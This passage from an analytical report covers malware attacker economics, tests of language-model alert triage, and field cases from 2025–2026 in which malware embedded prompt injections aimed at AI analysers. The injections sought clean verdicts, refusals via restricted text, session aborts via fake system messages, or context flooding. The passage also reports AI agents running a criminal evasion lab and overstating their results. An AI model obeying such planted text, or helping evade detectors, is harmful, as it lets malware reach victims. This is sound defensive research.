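Their model covers mass attackers but not groups that spend heavily on one chosen target. The attacker begins with an exploit for a flaw that affects a share θ of N computers. Owners gradually install patches or update their antivirus software, so the number of vulnerable computers after time t is

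N(t) = Nθe^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which owners protect their machines. Each vulnerable computer brings in revenue r. The attacker also pays for upkeep, such as disguising the malware again or registering new domains, but Allodi and colleagues treat this cost as negligible. The large expense is C, the fixed cost of developing another exploit.

If the attacker adds a second exploit at time T, so that the two together can reach a share θ′ of all computers, revenue becomes

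rN × [θe^(−λt) + (θ′ − θ)e^(−λ(t − T))]

The first term inside the brackets is what remains of the old targets. The second is the group of computers that only the new exploit can reach, which starts to shrink at time T. The attacker chooses T to maximise profit, counting later profits for less at a discount rate δ. The solution is

T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ′ − θ)N]

provided that the expression in square brackets is at least 1. An expensive exploit therefore arrives later. One that opens up many new computers, or earns more from each of them, arrives sooner. If a second flaw affects only the version of a program that the attacker can already exploit, θ′ equals θ and the new exploit adds no targets. This leads to the model's most distinctive prediction, that mass attackers will mostly use one exploit per software version and ignore the other flaws in it.

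The formula is better for predicting the direction of an effect than a date, because the date depends heavily on δ, the criminal's discount rate, which nobody can observe. Allodi and colleagues used typical rates from economics to predict only that the wait would be long, more than about 100 days.

### The test on Symantec's attack records

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records from more than a million computers whose owners had agreed to share data with Symantec. The data contained 1,573 distinct attack signatures, and the "two million attack signatures" in the paper's title are records of attacks. Each of the 2,324,500 observations describes two attacks, the delay between them, and how many computers received both.

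If the model is right, the second attack should usually exploit the same flaw as the first. Attacks on a different flaw in a different version of the same software should be less common, and attacks on a different flaw in the same version should be rarest. Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common in all four software categories the researchers examined. The rest of the predicted order held for browser plug-ins, but the results for server software were mixed, and office-type software had no attacks on different flaws to compare.

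The data for Internet Explorer at first contradicted the prediction. One pair of flaws in version 7 caused the whole discrepancy, and the public exploit for one was essentially a rearrangement of the exploit for the other. Since the second exploit took almost no effort to write, Allodi and colleagues count the case as support for their model. This is reasonable, although they came up with the explanation only after seeing the data.

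The estimate of how long exploits last comes from *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, Allodi and Massacci's 2015 analysis of the same records. For about 800 days after a first attack, a computer was more likely to be attacked again through the same flaw than through a different one. After 1,000 days, about 20% of the attacked computers were still receiving the original attack.

New exploits appeared well before they became the majority. The median delay before an attack on a different flaw was 117 days for server software, 214 for Internet Explorer and 454 for plug-ins. The researchers had expected this order because companies patch servers regularly, while most people at the time rarely updated their plug-ins. But they had no direct measurements of patching, and the difference between servers and Internet Explorer was only weakly significant.

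The two-year figure is uncertain for three reasons. The records cover only the three years from July 2009 to July 2012, so they could not capture the full life of an exploit that lasted longer than that. Symantec could record only attacks that its products detected, so any new exploits they missed would make attackers look slower than they were. And the 2021 model explained only about 10% of the variation in the number of computers attacked.

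Replacement may also have been slow because only a few people could write reliable exploits, or because criminals had trouble finding suppliers they could trust. Allodi and colleagues doubt the first explanation because many sellers competed in criminal markets, but they cannot rule it out with their data. If either explanation is right, lower development costs might not speed attackers up as much as the model predicts.

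### What happens when a new exploit gets cheaper

Under a simpler rule in the 2015 paper, an attacker switches to a new exploit when its earnings, minus the cost of developing it, exceed what the old exploit would still earn.

Suppose a new exploit always reaches 100,000 vulnerable computers, each of which earns the attacker $1 a year, and costs $50,000 to develop. Let λ be 0.35 a year, so that the number of targets halves in ln 2 / 0.35, or about two years. Counting one year's earnings at the current number of targets, the attacker switches when

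100,000 − 50,000 > 100,000 × e^(−0.35t)

When a new exploit costs $50,000 to develop, the old exploit's earnings have to fall below $50,000, which takes 1.98 years. If the development cost drops to $5,000, they only have to fall below $95,000, which takes 53 days.

This rule is short-sighted because it counts the whole cost against one year's earnings and leaves out the next replacement. A more careful attacker might choose the regular interval between exploits that gives the highest average profit over many years. The table compares the two approaches.

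| Cost of a new exploit | Switch under the simple rule | Best regular interval |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.0 years | 2.2 years |
| $5,000 | 53 days | 7 months |
| $500 | 5 days | 2 months |

The approaches nearly agree when exploits are expensive but diverge as exploits get cheaper. The first tenfold cut in cost shortens the wait by a factor of 4 to 14, depending on how far ahead the attacker plans. The table therefore supports the claim that cheaper exploits speed attackers up, but not a precise estimate of how much.

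The attacker's timing also depends on how fast old targets disappear. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which patching 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months. If it took exactly six months, λ would be about 4.6 a year, and under the simple rule the attacker would pay $50,000 for a new exploit after only 55 days. Real attackers seem to have taken about two years, so either many of their targets patched much more slowly or new exploits cost more relative to what they earned.

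### Why some changes take hours and others take years

The model predicts both the two-year exploit life and the replacement of domains every two hours, because it separates upkeep from new development. Registering a domain costs very little, and a blocklist can make the old one useless almost immediately, so attackers have good reason to replace it. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that criminals can automate the disguising of old malware in minutes. An attacker can therefore send out a new-looking file every day while relying on the same exploit for years.

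This also fits the antivirus record, in which cheap, automatically generated variants became routine while metamorphic viruses stayed rare.

Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine saved other virus writers from having to develop their own, and criminal markets similarly spread the cost of developing exploits across many attackers. For *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) gained access to a prominent Russian market and recorded the prices of 38 exploit packages. The median price of a stand-alone package was $3,000. Renting an exploit kit for about three weeks cost a median of $400, but the exploits in kits were older. Half of them had reached the market more than nine months after the flaw became public, compared with about two and a half months for those in stand-alone packages.

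Allodi found that when one exploit was priced twice as high as another, the odds that criminals used it on a large scale were half as high. This is only a correlation in one market, and sellers may have charged more for exploits that suited few buyers. But we would expect this pattern if cost limits how widely an attack spreads.

Sellers in this market typically replaced an exploit after six months, and the slowest updates took about two years. Combined with Google's measurements, this suggests that the first attackers may use a new exploit within weeks of the flaw becoming public, sellers update their products over several months, and the older exploit remains in most attacks for perhaps two years. These figures describe different groups, so they don't contradict each other. A forecast of when an evasion will first appear should use the shortest figure, while a forecast of when it will become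 routine should use a longer one.

Attackers can also make expensive changes quickly if they know their current method is about to fail. Many groups began to abandon Office macros before Microsoft's block took effect. In the model's terms, Microsoft had announced when earnings from macros would collapse, so it was worth paying for a replacement early.

The assumption most likely to fail is that upkeep takes attackers almost no effort. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise the model if defenders widely deployed a detector that recognised every variant of an attack. An AI triage tool that reliably judged what a file does, whatever it looks like, might come close to such a detector and make ordinary disguises much less useful. But attackers would probably try prompt injection long before they redesigned their malware, because it takes far less effort.

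### Criminals who paid for test oracles

A change takes little effort only if the attacker can find out whether it worked. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew exactly how the filter made its decisions. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call that assumption unrealistic and study how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to evade it. They found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence as the spam filter did.

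Malware authors have the same problem, and court records show that many of them paid to solve it. The best documented test oracle is Scan4You, a service that customers used to check whether antivirus products would detect their files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, Ruslans Bondars ran it from Latvia from at least 2009 until 2016, and it had at least thousands of users at its height. A jury convicted him in May 2018.

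One customer used Scan4You to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from US stores and cost one retailer about $292 million. Los Angeles Times' *Hacker linked to Target data breach gets 14 years in prison* (2018) connects the service to the 2013 breach at the retailer Target. Another customer used Scan4You to help develop Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. Citadel's developer built access to Scan4You into the toolkit.

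These figures don't show how much damage Scan4You caused, because some of the attacks might have succeeded without it. The same goes for the $20.5 billion loss that the court found when it sentenced Bondars. The records are much stronger evidence that serious criminals thought testing was worth paying for.

Criminals could already get verdicts from legitimate scanning services, but those services share uploaded files with antivirus companies, which can then learn about the malware before its release. Scan4You promised not to share anything, so its customers were paying for secrecy as well as verdicts. Bondars argued that his service had legal uses and that he was not responsible for what customers did with it, but the jury convicted him.

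This help was cheap. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* estimates that the service could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013. If it had at least 1,000 paying customers then, they paid an average of at most $15 a month each. Trend Micro, a security company that helped the FBI with the case, concluded that running such a service was "neither easy nor lucrative" compared with online banking fraud.

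Prosecution may have reduced the use of these services, at least for a while. Trend Micro (2018) reports that Scan4You went offline in May 2017, somewhat later than the Justice Department's dates suggest. Trend Micro saw no significant growth afterward at the main competitor, VirusCheckMate, and inferred that most of Scan4You's users had stopped using public services of this kind. But the company could see only checks of web addresses and domains, not of files, and customers may have started testing privately. Trend Micro also reports that British authorities secured the conviction of the operator of reFUD.me, a similar service.

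The market still existed in 2025. On 27 May that year, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four domains and a server, taking the AVCheck service offline. France, Germany, Denmark, Portugal and Ukraine also took part in the wider effort, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Record reports that Dutch police described AVCheck as one of the largest services of its kind used by criminals.

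The people behind AVCheck also offered crypting, which disguises malware to make it harder for antivirus programs to detect. The U.S. Department of Justice says investigators bought services from the seized sites and confirmed that they were designed for crime. These statements come from police and from an affidavit supporting the seizure, so, unlike the claims in the Scan4You case, they had not been tested at trial. They suggest that a criminal could buy both the disguise and a way to test it from the same group instead of developing them.

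Court records miss attackers who test their malware in private. Anyone who can buy a security product can run it on their own computers, and a state-backed group would have little reason to trust a criminal website with its unreleased malware. The number of prosecutions is therefore a poor guide to how many attackers test before release. Attackers may find it even easier to test against AI triage in private, at least where it relies on a model anyone can rent or download.

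### An AI-assisted testing set-up

In June 2026 Sophos described a private testing operation in which AI agents did much of the work. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* reports that the attacker built a laboratory to test malware against EDR products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. A Claude model from Anthropic coordinated several other agents, which read published security research, prepared and ran tests, and wrote up the results. The project covered more than 70 evasion techniques. Sophos linked the activity to ransomware attacks and data theft by a still-active group that it did not name.

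Scan4You saved its customers the trouble of buying and running many antivirus products, but they still had to decide what to change after a failed test. In the operation Sophos found, agents did some of that work too. If they did it well, they would reduce the fixed cost C in the work-averse model as well as the cost of testing.

It is unclear how well the group's evasion techniques worked. According to the project's own documents, they became more successful after repeated testing, but the test data that Sophos could examine did not support this. Sophos thought the language models had probably made up some of the improvement. It also discovered the operation because its software flagged files from the testing directory. Sophos sells one of the products under test, so it has an interest in reporting that the evasions worked poorly, but it also has unusually direct evidence. For now, the case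 is better evidence that a criminal group was willing to automate this work than that automation greatly reduced the effort evasion takes.

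## Laboratory tests of AI triage

Investigators of real attacks seldom know how many they missed. In a laboratory, researchers plant the attacks themselves, so they can count how many an AI triage system mistakenly dismisses.

### What a filter gains and loses

Suppose an organisation's detectors raise 10,000 alerts, 10 of which come from real attacks. A language model then closes 90% of the false alarms and 40% of the attacks. Analysts have 999 false alarms and 6 attacks left to read. The share of alerts that are real has risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 168, but the model has closed 4 attacks that probably nobody will look at again.

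Whether this is a good trade depends on how many alerts people would have read without the model. A team with time to read only 1,005 alerts would find about one attack if it picked them at random and six if it used the filter. A team that could read all 10,000 would miss four attacks by using the filter. Reading a random 60% of the alerts would find about as many attacks as the filter does. The average organisation in Kohgadai's survey investigated about 72%, so it would find about seven of the ten attacks even if it chose alerts at random, one more than with the filter. The filter would still save a great deal of time, which analysts could spend investigating the remaining alerts more carefully.

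### A simulated company with an alert budget

The rates in this example are close to those Canale (2026) measured in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. Canale simulated a company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems, with 200 people, 343 devices and 23 internal services. Its 35 log sources recorded about 415,000 events a day. Canale inserted 26 types of attack, including compromised laptops, employees misusing emergency access and theft of an AI model's weights. The simulation also contained harmless activity that resembled attacks, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to an outage.

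Canale judged each detection pipeline mainly by its recall at no more than ten false positives a day, on the assumption that analysts' time is the scarce resource. This limit changes the ranking a lot. Signature rules found 73% of the attacks with 4,640 false positives a day, but none when held to ten.

The better pipelines combined weak signals about the same person, device or service into a risk score. If a signal has score s and its rule fires f times a day, its weight is

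w = s / (1 + f/10)

and each new signal raises the current risk r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

For example, a signal with a score of 0.8 from a rule that fires ten times a day has a weight of 0.4. One such signal gives a risk of 0.4, two in quick succession give 0.64, and three give 0.78, which is above the 0.7 needed for an alert. If the rule fired 990 times a day, the weight would be 0.008. This method found 49% of the attacks within the budget. It found 71% when the rules were tuned to the company's normal activity and some of the risk was passed on to connected people and devices.

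Canale then added a language model to the simpler version. In a two-day simulation with 73 attacks, the risk scores produced alerts for 39 of them. The model received each alert along with up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as a person's role and usual working hours. In the table, an attack counts as lost only if the model closed every alert about it.

| Who or what judged the alerts | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost |
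|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| The same model, with limits on what it could close | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, a larger Google model | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent that could search for more evidence | 9.3 | 9 of 39 |

The two models, acting alone on the evidence they received, removed about 90% of the false positives but also 31–44% of the attacks. A vendor could truthfully advertise the drop in false positives without mentioning the main drawback, the discarded attacks.

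The models detected signs of the attacks but classified them as harmless. None of their answers cited an event that was missing from the material. Their stated confidence did not reliably indicate when they were wrong. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Gemini 4 scored 0.18, and flash-lite scored 0.25, the same score as answering 50% every time.

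### How a deterministic policy limits the model

Canale's full pipeline uses the better risk scores and a deterministic policy, meaning fixed rules that decide in advance which alerts a model is allowed to close. It works like this:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program escaping from the container meant to isolate it, go straight to analysts.
2. Any other alert with a risk of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, without the model seeing it.
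3. The model judges the remaining alerts. It can close one only by calling it benign with at least 90% confidence.
4. Analysts receive everything the model does not close.

Canale ran this pipeline with Gemini 4 on three two-day simulations containing 209 attacks. The detectors found 127 of them, or 61%. Under the first two rules, 102 of these would have reached analysts regardless of the model's output, so only the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

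Most of the improvement came from the risk scores rather than the policy. When Canale replayed the same alerts without the policy, Gemini 4 lost only four attacks, with 2.5 fewer false positives a day. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks with the simpler scores and 67% with the better ones, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases. The better scores tended to raise several alerts about each attack, so one wrong verdict did less harm. Limits matter more for weaker models. In the earlier test, they preserved 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite would have lost, though they left many more false positives.

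A better argument for the policy is that it limits the damage if the model fails completely. If a fault or an attacker made the model close every alert it was allowed to close, analysts would still see 102 of the 209 attacks, or 49%. A model with authority over every alert could miss all 209. Canale also simulated an attacker that could see verdicts and try again. It got more attacks past the models working alone, but in the full pipeline it eliminated none of the seven it targeted. Seven attacks are too few to show that it never could.

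### What the policy cannot fix

After settling on this design, Canale tested it on three new simulations. The pipeline kept 57% of the attacks, again with 5.8 false positives a day. Gemini 4 lost four attacks this time, so its perfect record in the first three simulations was partly luck.

The results for new types of attack were much worse. Canale had written 16 attack types before tuning the detection rules and ten afterwards. In the first three simulations, the full pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks of the earlier types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the later types (17%). The detectors raised no alert about the other 67, and the model lost none of the later attacks, so a rule about which alerts the model may close could not have recovered the missed ones.

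Training the model can make it worse at judging unfamiliar attacks. Canale trained a small open model on labelled alerts that excluded the ten later types. After one round of supervised training, in which a model learns from correct answers, it wrongly closed 36% of the alerts from those types. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, then raised that figure in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. A second round of supervised training, used in place of reinforcement learning, reduced it to 13%.

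The rewards are a possible explanation. The model received 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. It received half a point for sending an attack to an analyst and nothing for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it scores 1 − 2p on average and sending it to an analyst scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is below 0.4. Few security teams would want to close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because increasing the penalty for closing an attack gave mixed results.

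The simulation was also easier for the pipelines than an ordinary company would be in some ways. Every system kept complete logs, and the two-day simulations contained about 49 attacks a day on a company of 200 people. Attacks are much rarer in an ordinary company, so nearly all the alerts reaching analysts would be false. The simulated company was also small, and when Canale multiplied its people and traffic by ten, one of the better pipelines fell from 62% to 32% recall within the budget.

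Canale's pipelines found the activity of a red team (people hired to imitate attackers) within the budget only once on real authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The test was hard because the pipelines work by combining several kinds of log and had only one. Even so, the result leaves little evidence that the 61% would carry over to a real network. Canale was testing an architecture from his own earlier essay, but he reports many results that count against it.

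### ALERT-BENCH: when the model has to find the evidence

In most of Canale's tests, the model received the relevant events with the alert, but human analysts usually have to look for them. ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, tests this part of the job. They replayed recorded logs from a four-day attack scenario through a working security-monitoring system, which raised alerts. The model started with one alert, searched the logs for relevant events, and then dismissed or escalated the alert. The test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack.

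Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and then answers.
- ReAct uses the result of each search to choose the next.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine reviews its own decision and may change it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes questions to check its decision, answers them, and then decides again.

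Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Self-Consistency missed 54.2%, and Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2% despite processing more than six times as much text as Direct-Prompt.

One cause was that the model often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. With ReAct, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. This error is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Across the five approaches, the model was right 937 times and wrong 211 times when it dismissed an alert after finding no records.

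Asking the model to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The approaches also ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, although a wrong dismissal is much less likely to be noticed than a wrong escalation.

These failures seem avoidable with the same model, since at least one approach caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts. Tsegai and colleagues therefore designed a sixth approach, AIDA, which gives separate roles to several copies of the model. One gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

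That is a large improvement, but the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. In hindsight, a team could have beaten AIDA by escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest. The team would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Only five attack alerts in the sample came from anything other than web scanning, and AIDA missed four of them. It did better in a second scenario with more varied attacks, missing one of about 20, so the approach may well be good, but the 3.1% miss rate is weak evidence about attacks unlike those in the benchmark.

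### Trials published by developers

Companies that build triage tools have access to better data than most outside researchers, but they also have products to sell. Microsoft's results for Project Ire depended heavily on which files it tested. On public collections of Windows drivers, Microsoft reports a recall of 0.83, and 98% of the files Ire flagged were malicious. Recall was much lower, at 0.26, on nearly 4,000 real files that none of the company's other automated tools could classify. Those files dated from after the language models' training cutoff, so the models could not have remembered the answers.

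Ire wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files in the harder test. Together with its recall of 0.26 and the 89% of its alarms that were correct, this implies that slightly more than half of the files were malicious. Malicious files are much rarer among ordinary files. If 1 in 10,000 were malicious and Ire's error rates stayed the same, only about 1 alarm in 1,500 would be real. Microsoft planned to use Ire in its Defender security products and hopes it will eventually classify files from any source, so it has an interest in the results looking good. The low recall is more believable because publishing it goes against that interest.

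Microsoft has also tested how people respond to an AI verdict. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial of the company's phishing agent in which 167 professional analysts judged real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, or about three times as many under less favourable assumptions. Most of the gain came from letting the agent close the emails it classified as harmless, so that nobody had to read them.

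The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the study. To test how mistakes would affect analysts, Bono gave some emails a false verdict and a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw a malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. Human review of every verdict, which most AI users in Kohgadai's survey practice, is therefore a weaker safeguard against the model's mistakes if the reviewer sees its answer first.

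Bono concludes that analysts gain little from checking the emails the agent has cleared. This conclusion favors Microsoft, whose product already closes those emails automatically. But the analysts still caught 54% of the emails that carried a false "not malicious" verdict, whereas automatic closure would have caught none. Whether checking is worth the time depends on how often the agent is wrong, and attackers who learned to fool it would increase its error rate. A rule that sends high-risk alerts to people before the model gives a verdict prevents the verdict from influencing their judgment, at least for those alerts.

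### How the tests compare

| Test | Data | Opponent | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale | Mostly simulated, some real logs | Mostly fixed, with small adaptive tests | Known and new, reported separately |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Recorded attack scenarios | Fixed | Few types in the main test |
| Microsoft, Project Ire | Public drivers and real files | Fixed | Harder files newer than the models' training data |
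| Bono | Real reported emails | Fixed, with some false verdicts added | Phishing only |

Researchers who simulate attacks know about every one, but they may have made them too easy or too similar. Live data contains realistic attacks, but nobody has a complete list of them. For example, *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that looks for attacks other tools have missed. Customers graded 1,088 of its alerts over 120 days and judged 80.1% correct. They could not grade attacks that both they and the agent had overlooked, so the live trial provides almost no information about recall.

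Small tests can mislead even when the correct answer for each alert is known. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a triage agent on six synthetic alerts. Its other figures imply only four of the six were attacks. An agent that missed 40% of attacks would still catch all four about 13% of the time.

A triage system trained by Zhao and colleagues also did worse on new attacks. It graded the risk of alerts correctly 93.8% of the time on data like its training set, but 72.1% of the time on a separate collection with different kinds of attack. Training on 500 examples from the new collection raised its accuracy there to 81.7%. The Android classifiers that Kan and colleagues tested also recovered much of their accuracy with a modest number of new labels. However, a security team can retrain a system this way only after someone has recognised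 the new attacks.

### What these tests leave out about attackers' effort

Most of the attacks in these tests were not designed to fool a language model. Malware writers presumably had antivirus software in mind when they wrote the samples given to Project Ire, and the phishing emails in Bono's trial were meant to deceive employees. The results show how AI triage performs before attackers have adapted to it, much as a new scanner's results in 1990 showed how it performed against viruses already in circulation.

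An adaptive opponent makes a test more realistic, but the researcher still decides how many attempts the opponent gets and whether it sees the verdicts. A criminal who can rent the same model might make thousands of attempts in private. Another might get only one attempt, against an organisation that never reveals its verdicts, and lose months of preparation if it fails. The two could have very different chances of success against the same triage system.

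Laboratory tests also leave out most of the information the work-averse model needs to predict when attackers will act. They can measure how many attempts an evasion takes, but not how much money it would earn or whether the attacker's existing methods still earn enough. The Cylance bypass, for example, worked well in tests but has no known criminal use.

A failed laboratory attack is also inconclusive, because criminals can keep trying for as long as they expect to profit, even after researchers would have run out of time or money.

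## Field reports of attempts against AI analysis since 2025

Malware authors have been writing text for AI analysts since at least January 2025. They put it in a comment or an unused piece of data, where it has no effect on how the program runs. Five cases have enough public detail to compare. The attackers wanted the model to return a clean verdict in the two cases from 2025, while in the three from 2026 they mostly wanted it to refuse the job or give up partway. None of the five seems to include a documented success against a triage system in real use.

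### 2025: attempts to get a clean verdict

FRUITSHELL is a short PowerShell script that opens a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on someone else's computer. It dates from January 2025, 21 months after VirusTotal launched Code Insight. A two-line comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, falsely describes the script as innocent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) listed FRUITSHELL among five kinds of malware with new AI features and marked it "observed in operations."

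That label means someone had used the script, not that the comment had worked. FRUITSHELL was publicly available, and Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. An attacker who downloaded it for the reverse shell might not have cared about the comment or even noticed it.

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program called Skynet to VirusTotal. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), it looked half-finished. It set up resources that it never used and printed its collected data to the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Along with many ordinary checks for virtual machines, it contained text meant to replace the instructions of an AI model analyzing the file and make the model report it as clean. Check Point Research gave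 the file to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the text. Check Point's shorter account, *AI Evasion*, adds that the company's analysis system flagged the file as malicious and pointed out the attempted prompt injection. The researchers could only guess whether the program's author had a practical aim, was curious or wanted to make a statement.

Check Point called Skynet the first documented case, but in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) of Cisco's security research group, Talos, names FRUITSHELL instead. Both claims can be true, since FRUITSHELL is older but Check Point published first. The date of the first known attempt could move back again if someone finds an older file, and it would already be 2023 if the reassuring comments that Socket described that year were meant for an AI.

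### 2026: attempts to make the model stop

The Hades campaign of June 2026 planted malicious packages in PyPI. Socket found a payload that began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material that AI models' safety rules restrict. The malicious code came after the comment, so a model that refused at the start would never reach it. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes Socket's assessment that this could cause refusals, confusion or a premature verdict "in weak pipelines." ESET's *GuardBreaker* adds that StepSecurity, another security company, found text meant to get a clean verdict in the same broader campaign. Neither account names a culprit. The attackers may have been trying several approaches at once, or different people may have built different packages.

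SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt in a Mac program that steals browser data and a copy of the user's stored passwords. The program contains 38 fake system messages about technical faults, formatted to resemble the internal workings of an AI triage tool. The messages are apparently meant to make the model treat its session as broken and abort, shorten or refuse the analysis. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, has high confidence that the program belongs to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea. SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on a model, or any case in which they stopped one.

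Someone uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal on 22 May, and a month later none of the service's static engines detected it. Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* later reported that 29 vendors detected it. The initial lack of detections is poor evidence that the fake messages worked, because conventional static engines have no language model to mislead, and new malware often goes undetected for a while without such messages.

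In September 2026 ESET reported a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script installed MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to deliver further malware. A comment in the script contained a request that AI models normally refuse to answer, so that an AI scanner might stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET takes this as a sign that the group expected its target to use AI. The group also checked for conventional analysis tools in other recent attacks, so the comment may have been one more simple precaution. ESET does not report that the comment worked.

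| Date | Malware | Reported by | Who was behind it | Intended result | Documented success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | FRUITSHELL | Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Unclear; the script was public | Clean verdict | None |
| June 2025 | Skynet | Check Point Research | Unknown | Clean verdict | None; failed against two models |
| June 2026 | Hades packages | Socket and StepSecurity | Not named | Refusal or confusion; sometimes a clean verdict | None |
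| June 2026 | macOS.Gaslight | SentinelLABS | Group aligned with North Korea | Abandoned, shortened or refused analysis | None |
| September 2026 | Script that installs MATCHBOIL | ESET | UAC-0099, aligned with Russia | Refusal | None |

Five cases are too few to establish a trend, but attackers have a plausible reason to prefer stopping the model. To get a refusal, they only have to trigger behaviour that its developers deliberately trained into it, whereas a clean verdict requires making it misdescribe code it has just read.

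What an attacker gains from a refusal depends on how the software around the model handles it. If the software sends unfinished analyses to a person, the attacker gains a delay at most and may draw attention to the file. If it lets through anything the model did not flag, a refusal helps the attacker as much as a clean verdict. A security team can check how its own system responds by submitting a file that the model will refuse to read.

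Some attackers have instead tried to overload the model with text. ESET describes an npm package whose main file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Useless instructions at the start of a virus posed a similar problem for generic decryption.

The UAC-0099 report came about three months after the reports on Hades, and both attempts relied on restricted material in a comment. UAC-0099 could have copied the idea from public coverage, much as criminals copied each other's replacements for macros. But the idea is simple enough that two groups could have had it independently, and the script may be older than ESET's report.

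### How far the technique has spread

Talos has the only systematic count. Fetterman identifies 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contain text meant to influence automated analysis. They belong to four families, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Other companies may use different names for the same malware, so adding Hades or Gaslight to the 84 could count some files twice.

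In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, its comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts, which Talos attributes to at least four separate actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, so the actors had copied only the comment. Not all of them were beginners, since one set of scripts that used the comment, which Talos calls ROZESHELL, was fairly advanced.

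This is good evidence that others reused the technique, although slowly. Nine scripts in 15 months is few for a technique that takes no effort to copy. As with Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine, a defender who learns to recognise the shared part can recognise it in any script that reuses it.

Talos found the samples with CAIRN, a toolkit it released in September 2026. CAIRN searches information about files, such as the text inside them, their behaviour in a sandbox and the labels antivirus engines give them, without downloading the files (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). It has up to 24 search filters for different signs of AI, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems.

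Unlike waiting for incident reports, this text search can find a file whether or not its text deceived anyone. But it finds only the kinds of wording that Talos thought to look for, in files that somebody uploaded. It could miss fake fault messages like Gaslight's, which need not address an AI. The 84 files are also not a count of attacks, because one author testing many drafts could account for a large share of them, and a single file could have reached many victims.

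### What the 35% success rate means

Talos also tested such text and found that the best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That figure is closer to a ceiling for the samples tested than to an average, though a future technique could beat it.

The value of repeating an analysis depends on how the successes were distributed across models. If attacks succeeded against every model about 35% of the time, a defender could run the analysis three times and investigate any file flagged even once. With independent runs, only about 4% of the files would evade all three. But the same 35% could come from a few models that were nearly always fooled and others that never were. Repeating the analysis on a vulnerable model would then achieve almost nothing, and its owner would need a different model or another kind of check.

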